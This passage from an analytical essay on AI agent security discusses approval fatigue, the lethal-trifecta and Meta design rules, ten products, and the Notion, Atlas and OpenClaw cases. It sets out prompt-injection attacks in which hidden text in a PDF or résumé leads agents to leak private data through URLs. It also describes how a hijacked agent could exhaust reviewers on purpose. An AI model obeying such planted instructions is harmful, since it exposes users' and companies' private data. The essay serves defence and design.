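Anthropic has an obvious interest in the result, because longer uninterrupted work makes Claude more attractive to customers. Its *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic also chose the comparison, paid for it and wrote it up. It did publish the raw counts, which helps, and none of the objections seems likely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. The study is therefore good evidence that routine approval prompts are poor supervision. It is weaker evidence that auto mode is good supervision, because auto mode let through 11% of clearly dangerous commands, which is hard to call reliable.

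Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real sessions avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but a model graded them, and users had chosen their own mode, so those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve each action themselves.

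### How much of the problem is fatigue

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate didn't change with session length.

One would expect a decline like this from approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many harmless ones. Testers who reached fifty prompts may also have been hastier from the start, which could explain part of the decline. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the overall result, since about five out of six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore have helped only a little.

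Shell commands are poorly suited to human approval because they may be long, they describe a technical step instead of its consequences, and they interrupt a person who is thinking about something else. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The low rate for permission prompts is partly correct, since most concern harmless commands, and someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different design. The contrast still suggests that people read more carefully when a request concerns an outcome they care about.

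Many users have stopped answering the approval prompts, so their agents appear to be under human supervision but have very little of it. In June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules covered either every command or a programming language such as Python, which can do nearly anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

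These measurements all come from Anthropic, but people outside the company describe the same behaviour. Invariant Labs saw users choose "Always Allow" in 2025, and Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real". PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of AI products, considers it "extremely implausible" that Antigravity's users will review every action, because the editor encourages them to run several agents in the background. All three are judging from experience and give no measured rate.

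### Approval outside coding

The experiment can't show how well people supervise an agent that books travel or pays insurance claims. "Pay €4,800 to this account" is easier to understand than a line of shell code, and a claims handler may know at once that the amount is wrong, which could make approval much more effective. But a handler who sees two hundred payments a day, nearly all of them correct, has the same reason as a programmer to stop reading them.

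Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025) lists Agentforce actions that have required human confirmation since August 2025, including cancelling an order, resetting a password, opening a support case and adding a comment to one. Salesforce warned that its agents would ask for confirmation more often as a result. There is good reason to check comments, because they can carry stolen data, as the attack on Atlassian's support tickets showed. But support staff add comments all day, and if they learn to confirm them without reading, they may confirm a password reset in the same way.

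It also matters who confirms an action. Agents like these may deal directly with customers. A customer's confirmation protects him against text that somebody else planted, but it doesn't protect the company if he is the attacker. In that case, separation of duty requires an employee to approve the action.

### Approval that could meet Meta's exception

Meta doesn't say what makes human approval reliable enough for its exception. The evidence suggests some conditions, which the invoice agent can illustrate.

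Ordinary code should handle the routine cases so that people see few requests. Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a month, and 380 match an unpaid order for the same supplier and amount. Code can approve those 380 by comparing records that the agent can't change. An accountant then has time to look at each of the other 20, instead of facing 400 requests that are nearly all correct.

Each request should describe a consequence that the accountant can judge, such as "€9,000 to an account this supplier has never used". The code should take the amount and account number from the pending payment and look up the supplier's history in the ledger. If the agent writes the description, a hijacked agent can describe a fraudulent payment as a correction to last month's invoice. The agent's explanation may still be useful, but the screen should show it separately and mark it as unverified.

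The agent also mustn't decide when to ask for human approval. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent judge when a plan or command needs human review, so an attacker who has hijacked the agent in effect makes that decision. The code that holds a payment for approval should run outside the agent, and the payment should stay blocked if nobody answers.

Approval should cover one exact action. If the amount or the account changes after the accountant agrees, the code has to request approval again. Approval therefore can't protect against an action when the person approving it doesn't know what it will do. Running Willison's malicious helper program is one example, and that program belongs in a sandbox whether or not someone approved the command.

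A hijacked agent could also cause fatigue deliberately by sending dozens of harmless requests before the harmful one. A limit on requests per session would prevent this, as long as the agent stops when it reaches the limit. After repeated blocks, auto mode instead goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The user then has to make decisions just when the session has begun to look suspicious, using the kind of approval that worked badly in Anthropic's own study.

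A second reviewer gives only modest extra protection if both reviewers see the same poor prompts. Two people who each approve 86.4% of dangerous commands would both approve about 75% of them, even if their errors were independent (0.864²). Improving the prompts would probably help more than adding reviewers.

A company can test its own reviewers with Anthropic's method, occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request that code will block even if a reviewer approves it. If the reviewers refuse 59 such requests in a row, the company can be 95% confident that they catch at least 95% of requests like those (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048), provided that the tests are independent and resemble what a real attacker would send.

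## Which products the rules exclude, and what compliance costs

Effective supervision takes people's time, and removing a capability limits what the product can do. If most of what people want from an agent needs all three properties, the two design rules would be safe but nearly useless.

Willison's rule is a warning to users, and Meta's is advice to developers. Neither has legal force, so a company can sell an agent that breaks both. In this section, a product is *allowed as it stands* if it already satisfies Meta's rule. It is *allowed after a change* if some setting or restriction would make it comply and still let it do its main job. It is *excluded as an unsupervised agent* if complying would take away the main thing people use it for.

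### Ten agents under both rules

For most of these products, the vendor's documentation describes what the agent can do. According to Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*, the workplace assistant Rovo draws on a company's documents and connected apps, and by default can also search the web and open public pages. Databricks' coding assistant Genie Code can't search the web until an administrator turns the feature on, according to *Search the web*.

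The evidence on two OpenAI products comes from the press. According to tbreak, ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on 9 July 2026, can act across a user's files and apps, including Google Workspace and Microsoft 365. MacRumors' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas Browser Is Shutting Down* (2026) reports that ChatGPT gained the ability in October to search, read and send iCloud Mail. Either agent satisfies Meta's rule if it asks a person before every consequential action, so the verdicts below apply to sessions in which it doesn't.

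| Agent and setting | Properties | Verdict under Meta's rule | Change that brings compliance | Does the change also end the lethal trifecta? | Function lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with iCloud Mail | A, B, C | Allowed after a change | It writes drafts; the user sends and deletes | Yes, if drafts load no outside images | Replies while the user is away |
| Atlas browser agent, logged in (closed August 2026) | A, B, C | Excluded | The user approves each consequential step, or logs the agent out | Only if logged out | Unattended work in the user's accounts |
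| Atlas browser agent, logged out | A, C | Allowed as it stands, if it has no private memories | None | No trifecta | None beyond the row above |
| Claude Code in auto mode, with network access | A, B, C | Allowed after a change | A sandbox with no secrets and few permitted sites | Yes, if the sandbox holds nothing private | Work on live systems; free choice of packages |
| Genie Code, web search off | B, perhaps C | Allowed as it stands, if no stranger can write to the company's data | None | No trifecta | Current documentation and news |
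| Notion Custom Agent with outside tools | A, B, C | Allowed after a change | Confirmation of every outside call, or no outside access | Only with no outside access | Unattended runs, or information from the web |
| Rovo with web access | A, B, and C if it can choose web addresses | Allowed after a change | An administrator turns off the web and any other route out | Yes | Answers that need the web |
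| ChatGPT Work with mail and files connected | A, B, C | Excluded | Approval of outgoing and destructive actions | No | Unattended work across apps |
| OpenClaw on the owner's computer | A, B, C | Excluded | A separate machine and accounts with nothing private | Yes | Help with the owner's own mail and files |
| Customer-service bot that sees accounts and pays refunds | A, B, C | Allowed after a change | Code limits it to one customer's record; staff approve refunds | Largely, since a customer can extract only his own data | Instant refunds |

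These are examples of the main types of agent, so the proportions are weak evidence about the market. Every agent here with all three of Meta's properties also has the lethal trifecta, because each can send private data out. Adding human approval satisfies only Meta's rule, because Willison's has no exception for it.

The first row's condition about images matters because an assistant can leak email without sending any. In *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, Willison describes a user who asked for a summary of recent mail. One planted message made the assistant submit to an attacker's form the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical.

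The verdict on Claude Code assumes that its automatic monitor, which missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own study, isn't reliable enough to count as supervision. A simpler option for the customer-service bot is to answer only from public help pages, in which case it lacks B and may run unsupervised. It can still embarrass its owner. The delivery company DPD switched off its bot in January 2024 after customers got it to reply with foul language, according to an article from *The Economist* republished by Mint.

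### Notion 3.0

Notion is a program where companies keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released on 18 September 2025, added agents that could read the workspace, open uploaded files and search the web. The next day, Willison reported a working attack in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*.

The attack came from CodeIntegrity, a security company. The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) reports that the company's researchers made a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but also contained, in white text on a white background, what read like an internal work instruction. When the user asked the agent to summarise the report, the agent collected clients' names, companies and revenue figures from the workspace and joined them into one string. It then put the string into a web address and passed the address to its search tool,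 which sent the data to the attacker's server.

Summarising one PDF doesn't require a client list or web access, but the agent had both because it handled every kind of request. If Notion had withheld web access from this session, the attack would have failed and the user would still have got the summary.

By 22 September Notion had improved its detection of hidden instructions and required users to approve suspicious links and any the model had written. Administrators could also turn off the agents' web access. Requiring approval follows Meta's exception for supervision, and turning off web access follows Willison's advice to remove a capability.

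The approval step came too late to prevent a data leak. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a user who uploads a job applicant's résumé and asks for help updating the company's hiring tracker. Hidden text in the résumé makes the agent add an image to the tracker, with the tracker's contents in the image's URL. Notion asked the user whether to trust the outside site only after it had saved the edit and the user's browser had requested the image. The attacker therefore received salary expectations and notes on candidates regardless of the user's answer.

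PromptArmor reported this on 24 December through HackerOne, a service that handles such reports. Five days later it received the reply that the report was "not applicable". Notion's team apparently hadn't seen the report. Notion fixed the flaw on the night of 7 January, the day PromptArmor published.

The hiring task is harder to fit within the rules than the summary, because the agent has to read a stranger's résumé and change a private document. Supervision was the right control, but it failed because it came after the action it was supposed to block.

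Notion's newer Custom Agents have stricter defaults. Notion's *Security best practices for Agent connections* says that the agent asks a person to confirm before it calls any outside tool that does more than read. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, it also pauses when it generates a web address that wasn't in the user's request. These pauses limit unattended work. A company can schedule an agent to run overnight, but if the agent needs an unfamiliar link, it sends a notification and waits.

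Notion also lists four things that make agents riskier: reading third-party content, accessing private information, connecting to external sources and completing tasks autonomously. The first three nearly match Meta's rule, and the fourth adds lack of supervision. But Notion presents the list as a reason for caution and lets customers use agents that do all four.

### Atlas with the user logged out

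OpenAI launched the Atlas browser on 21 October 2025 with an agent that could click and type on the user's behalf. In logged-in mode, the agent could use any site where the user had signed in. In logged-out mode, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, it used no existing cookies and entered no account without the user's specific approval. It could read any page (A) and fill in forms (C), but it couldn't open the user's mailbox or bank account, so it had little access to private data (B).

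OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) advertises tasks that illustrate what users lose when the agent is logged out. One is to order the ingredients for a dinner party. A logged-out agent could find a shop and perhaps fill a basket, but the user would have to sign in and pay. Another is to summarise the job advertisements the user looked at last week, which depends on the browser's memory of past visits. A third is to read a team's old documents, research the competition and write a brief, but a logged-out agent could do only the research.

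Those memories are also a gap in the protection. OpenAI's description of logged-out mode covers cookies and logins but not what ChatGPT remembers about the user, so a cautious user would have had to turn memories off as well. The option to approve a login during a task creates another gap, because an agent that has spent ten minutes on unfamiliar websites may already be following someone else's instructions when it asks to log in to the user's account.

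Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, recommended logged-out mode whenever a task didn't require the user's accounts. He considered logged-in mode most appropriate for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. His example of a riskier request was "review my emails and take whatever actions are needed". Willison replied that this left security decisions to users, which he considers an unfair burden on almost anyone.

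Users evidently wanted agents to do the riskier kind of task. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Atlas* release notes that the agent had become more persistent at tedious work, such as going through hundreds of emails. That work requires a login, and any of the emails could contain a planted instruction.

During logged-in work on sensitive sites such as banks, Atlas's agent was supposed to pause unless the user was watching. Willison tried a bank and GitHub just after the launch, and both times the agent carried on after he switched to another program. On other sites, supervision was optional. "You can watch it or you don't have to," OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025).

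OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026 and moved its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributes the closure to a decision to cut side projects and compete with Anthropic. The closure is therefore weak evidence about how well logged-out mode worked.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer and takes requests through messaging programs such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. According to *ASTELD*, the first version took requests through WhatsApp and carried them out by running commands and handling files. Meta's rule would have allowed that version if only the owner could message it and it opened no mail, web pages or downloads, because it would then have had B and C without A.

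It attracted modest attention for two months. On 29 January 2026 it took its present name and gained its marketplace for skills. Within four days it had 60,000 stars on GitHub, and by late April it had more than 360,000, the most of any software project on the site. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest better than use.

OpenClaw's popularity owed much to social media publicity and easy installation, so it doesn't show that people came for the missing safeguards. But *ASTELD* argues that the features that opened OpenClaw to people who can't program also caused its worst vulnerabilities: the messaging interface, the background program with access to the whole system, and the marketplace where anyone could publish. Early in 2026 the project had no security response team and didn't require anyone to review a skill.

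In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) examined more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw from January to July and found 162 that described a concrete security concern, or about 0.6%. Language models did the first sorting and may have missed some relevant posts. But a manual check of 200 randomly chosen rejected posts found none, so the true share is probably no higher than about 2%. One of the 162 posts described a set-up with its control interface exposed, its sandbox switched off and its passwords stored as plain text.

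The replies to those posts contained 543 suggestions for making OpenClaw safer. Many would bring an installation closer to compliance, but users had to add these protections themselves on each machine because the product didn't supply them. Isolation and narrower permissions reduce B, network restrictions reduce C, reviewing skills before installing them reduces A, and human approval is the exception Meta allows.

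Isolating OpenClaw to comply fully would remove its main attraction. On a spare computer with new accounts, it can browse and write programs but can't answer its owner's mail. Requiring approval might be less of a burden than one would expect, since the owner already exchanges messages with the agent. A request like "Send this reply to Anna?" is natural to receive on a phone, but an owner who gets eighty a day will stop reading them.

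### Whether an assistant needs all three

Schneier (2025) writes in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* that combining the lethal trifecta's three capabilities is "basically the point of AI agents". An assistant is valuable because it connects a person's private data to the outside world. People can already get a summary of a public web page without giving an agent access to anything.

Email is the hardest case. The *Economist* article notes that an inbox is both private and full of strangers' text, so an agent that can read it already has two of the trifecta's three parts. Even a small convenience can require all three. In 2024 Apple delayed a feature that would have answered the request "Play that podcast that Jamie recommended". The assistant would have had to search private messages, read something another person wrote and contact an outside service. The article treats the delay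 as a sign that Apple saw the danger, but this is a plausible guess, since it quotes nothing from Apple to confirm it.

Bowley, in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents*, applies the argument to agents meant to replace a worker. A finance assistant reads invoices, checks suppliers' websites and makes payments. A support agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Another agent scans a system's logs, searches the web for known faults and changes the system's settings. Each needs all three properties, and Bowley concludes that nobody can yet safely build them as fully autonomous agents.

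But he also describes safer versions. The finance assistant drafts payments for a person to approve, the support agent suggests refunds, and the third works only in a sandbox. These versions still do most of the reading, searching and writing, which takes most of the hours, but they can't finish the job alone.

How much time an assistant saves when it needs approval depends on how long the task takes to do by hand compared with how long it takes to check. Suppose a reply takes three minutes to write and thirty seconds to check. An assistant that drafts it and waits for approval saves two and a half minutes, or five-sixths of what a fully autonomous one would save. Archiving a newsletter takes two seconds by hand, and approving it takes about as long, so requiring approval removes the whole benefit. Actions that are quick to do by hand, such as archiving or labelling, are often easy to undo,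 and a developer can reasonably exempt the easily undone ones from approval if they expose nothing to outsiders.

Other tasks can be split across sessions. The Atlas user who wants a brief on the competition could have one session research the web without access to any company documents. A second session could then read the documents and the research notes together, with no way to send anything out or alter a file. The second session can't look up questions raised by the documents, because the search itself might reveal what they contain. This is inconvenient for a brief, but it may make splitting unworkable for fixing a fault in a live system, where each finding determines where to look next.

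Nobody appears to have published a test that runs the same tasks with an unrestricted agent and with one held to Meta's rule. The nearest substitute is the test of Microsoft's FIDES, in which the average completion rate fell from 84% without checks to 50% with them. The drop under Meta's rule may be smaller, because the test counted a blocked task as a failure, whereas a company could have an employee approve it. It may also be larger, because FIDES lets an agent with all three properties proceed when its data labels permit, which Meta's rule alone doesn't. The test also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

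The tasks most likely to need a person are those in which the right steps depend on what the agent reads. They made up over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks in that test, though the benchmark's tasks were written to test attacks, not to represent an ordinary working day. Narrowing what agents can do doesn't always make them perform worse. The reports from Kearns's medical application became more accurate when each agent had fewer tools and less data.

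### Features that Chromium didn't ship

The Chromium browser project has had a similar rule, the Rule of 2, since 2019. Its security team generally refuses new code that breaks the rule. On a page about memory safety, Chromium's developers write that insisting on the rule "is preventing Chrome developers from shipping features", but they don't name or count the features.

The reason the developers give is that handling untrusted data safely in C++ usually requires a separate process with few privileges, and each process uses memory. On Android phones, more processes mean that the system more often shuts down other apps and tabs in the background. The developers would like to give every website its own process for network traffic, which would greatly reduce the harm from a successful attack, but devices could not support that many processes.

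Chromium's developers kept the rule anyway and set out to make it easier to follow. About 70% of Chromium's serious security bugs are memory errors, so they began changing how they use C++ and exploring safer languages such as Rust. Code that can't corrupt memory doesn't need a separate process to satisfy the rule. The developers say eliminating bugs at the source takes fewer resources than any other way of staying ahead of attackers.

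Companies that harden their models could make the same argument, since much of the isolation would become unnecessary if a model never obeyed a planted instruction. But a memory-safe language excludes a whole class of errors by design, while training only makes a model less likely to obey, and testers have to estimate how much less. Chromium also kept refusing dangerous code while the safer methods were still being developed, whereas most makers of agents released the combination of capabilities before such methods were ready.

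Vendors rarely explain such decisions, so some of their reasons have to be inferred. One is that a company that refuses to combine private data, strangers' text and the power to act may have no agent to sell, whereas Chromium can refuse a feature and still have a browser. Competition adds pressure, because a company that waits can expect its customers to try a rival's product. Schneier wrote in September 2025 that "everyone is rushing to deploy these systems without considering the risks".

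Publicly known losses have also been small so far, and they fall largely on users. "We've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this," Willison told *The Economist* that same month. When OpenAI announced Atlas, it warned that its safeguards wouldn't stop every attack and told users to weigh the trade-offs. A bank that had to repay every customer whose agent was hijacked would probably choose stricter defaults.

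Some vendors believe the danger has become manageable. Willison reports that at a conference in the summer of 2026, Anthropic's Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar said almost everyone at the company uses auto mode. Wu then said that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". People who run a tool on their own code care whether it is safe, but they may still be wrong about how safe it is.

The last difference is that Chromium programmers need approval from reviewers who can refuse it, while OpenClaw had no such reviewers. Larger companies have security teams, but Meta's rule gives those teams a criterion but no veto. Databricks still chose to leave web search off until an administrator turns it on. OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional, so its restrictions are off by default.

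### When the user assembles the agent

A vendor that follows Meta's rule can't guarantee that its customers will, because an agent has the combined properties of all the tools it uses in a session. Suppose a user connects an MCP server that searches the company's customer records, which gives the agent B. The user then connects another that opens web pages, which gives it A, and also C because a web address can carry data. Neither server breaks the rule alone, but an agent that uses both has all three properties.

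Tools that each satisfy the rule can easily break it when combined. Each tool can have any one or two of the three properties, which makes six kinds. Of the fifteen ways to pair two different kinds, six produce an agent with A, B and C. The proportion rises with three or four servers, and some people connect a dozen.

The supplier of a tool can't prevent this, because it doesn't know what else the user has connected. It can describe its tool honestly and offer a read-only version. The user knows which tools are connected, but would have to work out the properties of each one and keep that list up to date. Willison wrote that end users who enable Notion's connections to GitHub, Gmail and Jira are unlikely to understand the threat.

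Company administrators can do more, although their settings may not cover everything they seem to. Atlassian warns administrators that a connected tool may still work after they turn off Rovo's web access. Turning off web access to remove C could therefore leave C in place. Sharing an agent also makes its properties harder to count. Notion's *Custom Agents Sharing and Permissions* explains that a Custom Agent has its own permissions, so colleagues can use it to get information they couldn't open themselves. An agent built for the finance team may reach more people than its builder intended.

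The maker of the application that runs the agent is in the best position to act, because its software can detect every connected tool. Some makers already intervene. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has an agent that builds apps for customers. It prompts the app's author to approve each integration it adds, and people who later use the app get only what the author approved. One identifiable person therefore decides before the app runs. But a prompt about each integration doesn't show the author what the integrations can do together. A more useful warning would appear when a new tool supplies the missing third property, and would name the tools that supply the other two.

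Notion's default comes closer to enforcing the rule, since its agents ask before using any outside tool that can do more than read. But a tool that appears only to read can still leak data, as the search tool did in the 2025 attack on Notion. Every call to an outside server also gives the server's operator whatever the agent puts in the query. Notion acknowledges that a malicious server could copy all the data that passes through it, and that Notion hasn't reviewed the custom servers its customers add or verified their labels.

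An application that followed the rule strictly would therefore treat an unknown server as having all three properties until a trusted person had established otherwise. It would let the agent use that server only with approval, or in a session with no private data. Customers would see many more approval prompts in the first weeks, and some would turn them off. Without this default, the check is left to users who are connecting a calendar, a mailbox and a web reader, and who have probably never heard of either rule.
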